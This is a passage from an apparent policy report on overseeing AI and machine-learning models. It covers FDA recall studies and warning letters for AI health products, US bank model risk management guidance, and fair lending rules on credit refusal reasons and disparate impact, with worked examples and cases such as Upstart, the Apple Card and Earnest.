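Lee and colleagues also compared devices with and without a publicly reported clinical validation study, including studies that used previously collected patient data. Devices without one had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of other devices (2.4 to 14.6). Each estimate adjusts for the other factor, for medical specialty and for whether clearance came before 2020. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of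 required clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of recalls. Dai suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had published no evidence that the device worked.

Ren and colleagues studied the time from authorisation to recall, up to August 2024, and adjusted for more than 30 characteristics. Makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose records were unclear on this. After adjustment, the gap was much smaller. Devices with unclear records had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe the missing information as a risk factor because they accepted any association with at least an 80% probability of being real under their model.

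Hardware was much more clearly associated with recalls. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After adjustment, the recall rate for the combined products was 4.45 times the rate for standalone software, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66.

This may explain part of what Lee and colleagues found, since they did not adjust for hardware. A quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems such as scanners with AI features, and Alshahrani found that seven large manufacturers account for 72% of these. Scanners often reach the market without a clinical study of the AI feature, and can break down for mechanical reasons. A scanner recalled for a mechanical fault would add to the recall rates of large public companies and of devices without clinical studies, even if its algorithm worked correctly.

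Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much. They adjusted for whether a device had problem reports, but poor testing could cause problems in use that then lead to a recall. Adjusting for the reports would hide some of the effect of poor testing. Field safety notices are another difficulty because makers issue them when they correct a device, so a notice and a recall may record the same event.

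Neither study can therefore show that requiring clinical trials would reduce recalls, though both are consistent with that view. Recalls are also a poor measure of how often algorithms fail, because a company with more customers and a better complaints procedure will find more faults. Lee and colleagues note that they could not count software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a bad model would appear to have had no problem. Comparing devices' error rates in hospitals would be a better test of whether clinical studies help, but no public database records those rates.

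### Warning letters

The FDA sends a warning letter when it believes a company has broken the law. The letter lists the alleged violations and usually asks for a reply within 15 working days. It does not impose a fine, but the FDA can later seize products or seek a court order.

Three letters in 2025 concerned AI health products whose makers had not obtained clearance. In *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), dated 10 February, the FDA objected to the marketing of Exer Scan, an app that analyses how people move. Exer Labs had listed it as equipment for measuring exercise, a category exempt from 510(k) review. But the company's website advertised AI for screening and treating patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, which the FDA considered a new intended use. Inspectors also found that the company had no procedures for controlling the product's design, handling complaints or correcting recurring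 faults. For example, after a customer complained that a software update had failed to install, the company changed the design without considering whether the fault was part of a wider problem.

Exer Labs sent the FDA plans for correcting these failures by March 2025, and the FDA said it would need to inspect the company again. The product was still listed as exempt when Hogan Lovells' *AI Health Law & Policy* reviewed the case after the letter.

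SeniorLife Technologies relied on the same exemption for an app it marketed for detecting early signs of Alzheimer's disease (Covington, *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update*, 2025). The FDA (2025) sent the company a warning letter on 21 August, after an inspection in March. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand*, the company had also falsely advertised FDA approval and had not carried out a quality audit since its founding in 2022. SeniorLife does not appear to have received a close-out letter, which the FDA sends when it is satisfied that a company has addressed its violations.

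Whoop, which makes fitness bands, disputed that its Blood Pressure Insights feature was a medical device. The feature estimates blood pressure and displays the result on a coloured gauge. Whoop argued that this was wellness information, and it met FDA officials twice in May 2025 to discuss the feature. In its letter of 14 July, the FDA (2025) objected that Whoop was selling the feature without clearance. The agency considered blood pressure estimation inherently diagnostic, even without mention of a disease, and warned that a falsely normal reading could delay treatment.

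Whoop refused to disable its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The FDA (2026) closed the case on 17 June 2026, citing Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling. By then the FDA had relaxed its guidance on wellness products, which a later section covers.

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, used AI agents to help it follow FDA rules by writing its drug specifications, manufacturing procedures and production records. Inspectors found that it had sold drugs without first checking, as the law requires, that its manufacturing process worked reliably. The company replied that it did not know about this requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's letter of 2 April, held the company responsible and said that a qualified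 person in its quality unit must review anything an AI agent produces to help it follow the rules. Purolea stopped making drugs at the site.

This was the first FDA warning letter about AI as a compliance tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*. Purolea would probably have received a letter even if it had not used AI, because inspectors found insects and filth in the building and the company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), thought the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to using AI to draft documents.

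The FDA could build all four cases from product claims, labels and company records, without measuring how often a model was wrong. It did not accuse any company in the letters of selling an authorised model whose accuracy had declined. To make that accusation, it would need performance data from hospitals, which most makers do not have to collect. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Congress later told it to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee such monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service.

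## How bank supervisors examine models

Large banks track how accurate their models remain in use, partly because supervisors ask to see the results. Model risk management is the system a bank uses to list, test, approve and monitor its models.

The OCC issued guidance for examining credit scoring models in 1997 and guidance on validating models in 2000. In 2011, the two main US agencies described the whole procedure in *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had relied on models that underestimated how many loans and investments could go bad at the same time.

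### The procedure inside a bank

The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is building or has recently retired. An entry might give the model's purpose, its owner, its known weaknesses and the date of its last test. Without an inventory, the bank's managers and examiners cannot tell which models they have overlooked.

The bank then ranks the models by importance. Under current US guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much business it affects. A model used to help decide who gets a mortgage would rank far above one used to choose which customers receive a brochure. The bank also considers how complex each model is and how good its data are. For a minor model, the bank may only need to check occasionally that the model is still minor.

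Developers keep a record of the model's purpose, data, design and test results. The 2011 guidance asked for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand how it works. Good tests include cases from a later period than the training data, because a lender will use the model on future applicants.

People who did not build the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, then validate it. They question the design, repeat or extend the tests, and may compare the results with those of a simpler model. The agencies call this "effective challenge". It requires expertise, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get a profitable model changed or stopped. Validation normally comes before first use. The seller of a purchased model may refuse to share the code or training data, but the agencies still expect the bank to test how well the model performs.

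Once the model is in use, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. The bank also monitors changes in its products, customers and markets that could make the model less reliable.

An examiner reads the records from all these steps. A typical review starts with the inventory and moves to the validation reports for a few important models. The examiner asks what faults the validators found and whether anyone fixed them. Like an FDA reviewer, the examiner relies mostly on tests that the firm has run or paid for. But a bank examiner can return the next year and ask how the model has performed since.

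### Why this suited machine learning

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. An ML system that predicts loan defaults met that definition, so supervisors could examine it without a new rule. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what actually happened, works even when nobody can follow the model's inner workings, provided the bank eventually learns the actual outcomes. Monitoring can also reveal drift.

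Model validation does not fit machine learning perfectly. A validator can consider whether each of 15 inputs makes sense, but not each of 5,000. If developers retrain a model every week, a validation that takes two months will always be out of date by the time it is finished.

Model risk management reflects prudential supervisors' focus on solvency. A model could predict repayment accurately and still treat some groups of applicants unlawfully, so lenders need separate fair lending tests. Conduct regulators have nonetheless borrowed from model risk management. In its 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry*, FINRA suggested that brokers keep an inventory of their AI models, assign each a risk rating, and test the models before and during use.

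### A worked example: the applicants change

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which personal loans will default. The bank sorts the applicants in its development data into five score bands of equal size. After launch, the bank begins taking applications through a price comparison website, and more of its applicants have low scores.

Banks often measure such a shift with the population stability index (PSI):

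PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of development applicants in band i, aᵢ is the share of recent applicants in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bank adds up the results for all the bands. The index is zero if each band has the same share of both groups, and it rises as the differences between the two groups grow.

| Score band | Development share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI | Predicted default rate |
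|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 36% | 0.094 | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 0.016 | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% | 0.002 | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 0.041 | 1.5% |
| 5 (highest) | 20% | 8% | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.263 | |

By a common industry rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little has changed, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The US guidance leaves banks to set their own limits. The rule of thumb can mislead when samples are small, because with ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09.

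A PSI of 0.263 indicates a major shift, but the model may still be accurate. If the bank lends to everyone in the table, the model's predictions imply that the default rate will rise from 4.6% to 6.6%, or 664 defaults among 10,000 recent borrowers. If about that many default, the model still works, although the bank has taken on more risk than it planned. If 900 default, the model underestimates the risk of the new borrowers. The bank can calculate the PSI within weeks, but it may have to wait a year or more to count the defaults.

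In the meantime, the bank should rule out a data error, such as the website sending monthly income where the model expects annual income. It can calculate the same index for each input to find out what has changed. It might also limit lending through the website or add a safety margin to its predicted losses. When the defaults arrive, the bank can check whether low-scoring borrowers still default more often than high-scoring ones. If they do, but every score band defaults more than predicted, the bank can recalibrate the model by raising its predictions. If the scores no longer separate good borrowers from bad, it needs to rebuild the model. The validators should review either change.

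In 2011 the agencies wrote that adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model "is warranted" when its results consistently fall outside the bank's own limits. In the 2026 version, they softened this to "may be warranted".

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew several related documents, including the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

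| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; not simple arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Which banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
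| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Force | Supervisors' expectations | No enforceable standard |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The $30 billion threshold leaves out most US banks, although the agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. State supervisors may fill some of the gap. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), these supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

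The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the new guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. This makes an examiner's job harder. If the bank in the example above ignored the shift in applicants, an examiner could once have cited the guidance. Now the examiner would have to argue that ignoring the shift was unsafe, possibly before any loans had gone bad.

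The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but banks generally treated it as a standard they had to meet. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office considered it a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines rules broadly to let Congress review them, so the finding did not make the guidance enforceable against banks.

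### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic systems carry out tasks with limited human direction, such as sending payments or changing records. Banks are to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems using their own risk management practices. Other AI models remain covered.

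The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, so a language model that only drafted letters arguably fell outside it even before the exclusion. The exclusion matters more for language models that produce numbers or categories, such as a risk score for a business loan application or a label marking a payment as suspicious.

The guidance can also cover only part of a single decision. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from their bank statements, and a conventional model uses that figure to predict default. The guidance covers only the conventional model, though a misread income could change the result. A careful validator would still notice the problem, because validating the conventional model includes checking the quality of its data.

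In April the agencies promised to ask the public about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said this request for information would come "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Federal financial regulators made a similar request in March 2021, asking how financial institutions used AI, how they controlled it and what difficulties they faced, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021).

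On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use when examining banks' use of "super intelligence", a term it adopted from an executive order and uses for what it previously called AI. According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other systems.

The framework ranks a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Examiners can consider whether the bank has defined what a system may do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in.

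Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It suggests adapting model risk management to systems that can give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating. The framework is for OCC examiners, so it does not by itself determine what the Federal Reserve or the FDIC will look for.

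### Arguments about the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion can point out that the older methods depend on comparing a prediction with a known outcome. A bank can check whether a loan defaulted, but there is no single correct reply to a customer's complaint. The American Banker article says that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful projects, and it supports removing the guidance for that reason. Detailed guidance could also become outdated quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical at the current pace of change, though banks still have to deal with the risks.

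The American Banker article's main objection is that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, but the bank cannot know which answer will satisfy them. The article also warns that when several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It cites a Deloitte report on companies in general, not just banks, in which nearly three-quarters planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years but only 21% had mature systems for governing them.

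Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that supervisors could already do more, because examiners have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion.

The argument for the exclusion is strongest for open-ended writing and weakest where a language model extracts facts or sorts cases, since a bank can check those outputs against known correct answers. Much of model risk management does not depend on numerical outputs. A bank can list a chatbot, name the person responsible for it, limit its use and have independent staff try to make it fail. The OCC's November framework includes most of these steps, which suggests that the agencies could have adapted the old method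 instead of excluding the new systems.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority took a broader approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Like the US guidance, it leaves out many smaller banks. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which is broad enough to cover a system that produces text, though SS1/23 does not single out generative AI. Banks must make a senior manager responsible for model risk management.

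In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply stronger controls to the more important uses. The authority took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition after it issues the final version. These would still be guidelines, so they would go further than the United States mainly in what they cover.

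The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has also consulted on AI practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked for comments on where the draft might be too rigid, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*. In a 1 May speech published by the Federal Reserve, she had already said that other risk management practices should support banks' adoption of generative and agentic AI.

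### What examiners have found

The public knows more about what examiners ask banks than about how banks answer. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 US examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. All of this information came from unnamed sources.

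US rules treat examination reports as confidential, and a bank generally may not publish its own report without the agency's permission. Agencies usually publish formal enforcement orders, but examiners settle most problems privately by telling the bank what to fix. Supervisors defend this secrecy by arguing that banks speak more openly in private and that publishing a critical report could start a run on deposits. As a result, outsiders cannot count how many ML models examiners have criticised, or tell whether banks fixed them.

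Bank supervisors rarely publish their examination records, but the Federal Reserve released much of its record on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank collapsed in March 2023. In 2022 the bank had changed its interest-rate model to assume that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer. This made the bank look safer without changing any of its investments, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its review that the change was poorly supported. Examiners formally criticised the bank's interest-rate modelling in November 2022, about four months before it failed. The model was conventional, but the case shows that examiners can identify a bad model and still act too late.

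Supervisors may now find it harder to act early. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator warned these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has shown that supervisors can publish general findings without identifying banks. In 2024 it reviewed how a group of banks managed AI models, including generative AI, and that December it published the good practices it had seen. US agencies have published no comparable review of generative AI in banks.

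## Lending decisions: reasons for refusal and tests for discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they turn an applicant down, and forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or national origin. Both duties apply whatever kind of credit model a lender uses and however accurate it is. The CFPB sets out the details in Regulation B.

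### How a lender finds the reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses credit sends the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can list its main reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Telling applicants only that their score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so lenders usually stop at four. An accurate notice lets an applicant correct a mistake in a credit file or see that the lender relied on something it should not have used.

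In a traditional scorecard, each feature of an application earns a number of points. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 600.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 90 | 125 | −35 |
| Length of credit history | 110 | 130 | −20 |
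| Recent credit applications | 95 | 105 | −10 |
| Income | 265 | 250 | +15 |
| Total | 560 | 610 | −50 |

The notice would give the first three features as reasons, in that order.

An ML model does not assign a fixed number of points to each feature, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Many lenders therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the average applicant scores 700. A high card balance alone would lower the score to 660, a short credit history alone would lower it to 680, and an applicant with both scores 620. The card balance lowers the score by 40 points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, an average of 50. The short history lowers it by 20 or 40 points, an average of 30. The two averages add up to the full 80-point drop, and the card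 balance is the main reason for it.

This ranking can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose card debt lowers a score by 60 points in total, but the model contains three overlapping measures of it that each account for 20 points. If four other features lower the score by 40, 30, 25 and 22 points, they will take all four places in the notice, and the applicant will not learn that card debt lowered the score the most. A lender can avoid this by grouping related features before ranking them.

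The software also has to fill in a value for any feature it leaves out. If it picks values ignoring the other features, it may score impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If it uses only realistic combinations, it may assign part of the effect to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. In both cases the notice could give a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

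### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit. The bureau pointed out that lenders had long used advanced methods and still explained their decisions, according to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022).

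A second CFPB circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. It said lenders could not tick the closest item if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal had limited effect because the duty to give reasons for refusal comes from the statute and Regulation B. The bureau did not change the rules on adverse action notices when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026. Lenders have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to ML, but a court could still reach the circular's conclusion.

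### Measuring a difference between groups

A discrimination claim can allege disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, or disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reproduces the old federal test for disparate impact. Under that test, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

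Analysts often start with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 1,200 of 2,000 white applicants (60%) and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants (42%), the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70. Lending law sets no threshold, but many analysts look more closely at ratios below 0.80, a figure borrowed from federal guidelines on hiring.

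A low ratio of one group's approval rate to another's does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts. The ratio may also be inaccurate outside mortgage lending, because analysts estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race for these other loans.

The lender then looks for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap. Developers may produce hundreds of versions by removing a feature, changing the weight of some training cases, or adding a penalty for group differences during training. The table compares the original model with two invented alternatives, all with the same total of 1,620 loans. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted.

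| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 1,200 (60%) | 420 (42%) | 0.70 | 65 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.778 | 1,150 (57.5%) | 470 (47%) | 0.82 | 66 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.740 | 1,100 (55%) | 520 (52%) | 0.95 | 86 |

The first alternative would approve 50 more Black applicants with about one extra default, so the lender would struggle to defend the original model as necessary. The second would lead to 21 more defaults, and the lender could reasonably argue that it meets the business need less well. No federal rule has ever set how much accuracy a lender must give up. The lender should also test its chosen version on fresh data, as with a retrained medical device.

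The CFPB reported in January 2025 that its examiners had used open-source software to build alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. The alternatives appeared to reduce racial disparities considerably with comparable accuracy. This suggests that some lenders had not searched thoroughly for less discriminatory models, although outsiders cannot check the result because the bureau did not name the lenders.

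### Upstart

In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to the online lender Upstart. Upstart's model used applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records, and the company wanted assurance that this was acceptable. CFPB staff said they did not intend to recommend action against Upstart under ECOA over the model, and Upstart agreed to test it and report the results.

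In 2019 the bureau published some of those results. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower, and the tests showed no group disparities that called for further analysis. But Upstart ran the tests itself, and the traditional model was built for the comparison.

The CFPB renewed the letter in 2020 for three years. In 2022 Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add many variables to the model. The bureau needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to end the arrangement, which the bureau did that June. The one-time approval was poorly suited to a model that changed often, a problem that also arises with medical devices.

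Upstart had also agreed with two advocacy groups to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates and identified an alternative model that narrowed the gap. When the firm issued its final report in 2024, it and Upstart still disagreed about how much accuracy the company should have to give up.

### The Apple Card

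In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs Bank USA, which issued the card and held a New York state charter.

The department obtained thousands of pages of records, interviewed witnesses and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, in either treatment or impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit scores, debts and incomes, and the bank assessed each spouse separately. But the department criticised the bank's customer service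 and lack of transparency. Customers had suspected bias partly because the bank could not readily explain its decisions.

This is stronger evidence than Upstart's tests because a regulator analysed the applications itself. It also shows why a few striking cases are a poor guide to whether a model discriminates.

### Earnest Operations

In July 2025, Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state accused it of discriminating against some applicants and of giving others inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest denied breaking any law.

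According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's refinancing model gave applicants a lower score until September 2017 if many former students of their college had defaulted on their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without assessing their ability to repay.

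Earnest employees who rejected an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some educational features that had lowered applicants' scores, so employees picked another reason. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

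The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. People had chosen the variables and weights in the refinancing model, and underwriters could overrule it until 2018. Earnest then built another model partly to reproduce these earlier decisions. If those decisions were biased, a model trained to copy them could learn the same bias.

Earnest agreed to test its models every year, keep an inventory of them, use interpretable models for credit decisions and check that each reason in a notice is accurate. It may no longer use college default rates or college rankings. The settlement gives no approval rates by race, so outsiders cannot calculate an adverse impact ratio. The faulty notices are easier to assess, because a notice could not be accurate if the menu of reasons left out the true one.

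### Hello Digit

The CFPB can also take action over an algorithm under the general ban on deceiving consumers. Hello Digit offered an app that estimated how much money customers could spare and moved it from their current accounts into savings. The company promised never to transfer more than customers could afford and offered a "no overdraft guarantee". According to the CFPB, the transfers regularly caused overdrafts, and the company often refused to repay the fees. It also kept interest it had told customers it would not keep.

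Hello Digit's records provided much of the evidence, including nearly 70,000 customer requests for reimbursement of overdraft fees. In August 2022 the CFPB ordered the company to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused. Hello Digit neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bureau could prove its case by comparing the company's promises with customers' experience, without showing why the algorithm made bad estimates.

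### The end of the federal disparate impact rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. In July the OCC told its examiners to stop checking banks for it, and in November the CFPB (2025) proposed removing it from Regulation B. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but the bureau adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

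Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". A neutral feature that acts as a proxy for race can be unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people by race. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements and images. NCLC expects this to make it easier for lenders to exclude groups when targeting online advertisements.

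Mortgage applicants keep more protection because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate impact claims. A CFPB rule cannot change that ruling. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but the repeal would not change the ruling either.

The CFPB's main argument is legal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB wants to eliminate disparate impact claims under ECOA* (2025) reports the bureau's point that the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. ECOA also lacks the wording about effects that the court relied on in the housing case. NCLC replies that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law, where such claims already existed, and that regulators had read ECOA as allowing them for about 50 years. Judges no longer have to defer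 to an agency's reading of a statute, so the bureau's new reading does not settle whether ECOA allows these claims.

The bureau also expects the rule to reduce lenders' costs and thinks some borrowers may get lower prices. However, it had no data to estimate the savings, and it acknowledged that other borrowers could face greater barriers to credit, according to the GAO.

Critics also argue that disparate impact rules push lenders to consider race when choosing a model. In the example above, the first alternative would also approve 50 fewer white applicants. Supporters of searching for alternative models reply that the chosen model applies the same criteria to everyone and never uses an applicant's race. The objection has some force, particularly if a lender keeps adjusting a model until its approval rates match a target. It is much weaker when the original model relies on a feature that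 adds almost nothing to its accuracy.

The legal arguments over whether to require proof of intent are more evenly balanced than either side suggests, but the practical case against requiring it is strong for machine learning. A developer can train a model on thousands of features with no intent to discriminate, and the model may still combine several of them into a close substitute for race. A rule that requires proof of intent will rarely cover such a model.

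The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., to overturn the rule. Its case was still under way when two other organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). NCLC is among the lawyers for the plaintiffs in the second case, according to Rouzer (2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

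### What the states can do

State laws on credit discrimination do not depend on the CFPB's reading of ECOA. NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York particularly strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. The attorneys general of 14 states maintain in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies cannot rewrite civil rights statutes. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to expand state enforcement in lending and housing.

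New Jersey's disparate impact rule took effect in late 2025, and lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call it the most aggressive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association sued in September 2026 to block the rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

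States also have less access to the largest lenders' models. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, a state can sue a national bank for breaking state fair lending law, but it cannot examine the bank as the OCC does. New York could study the Apple Card's data because the issuing bank held a state charter. A state would generally need enough evidence to sue a national bank before it could make the bank hand over its data.

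## Cases against trading firms and investment advisers

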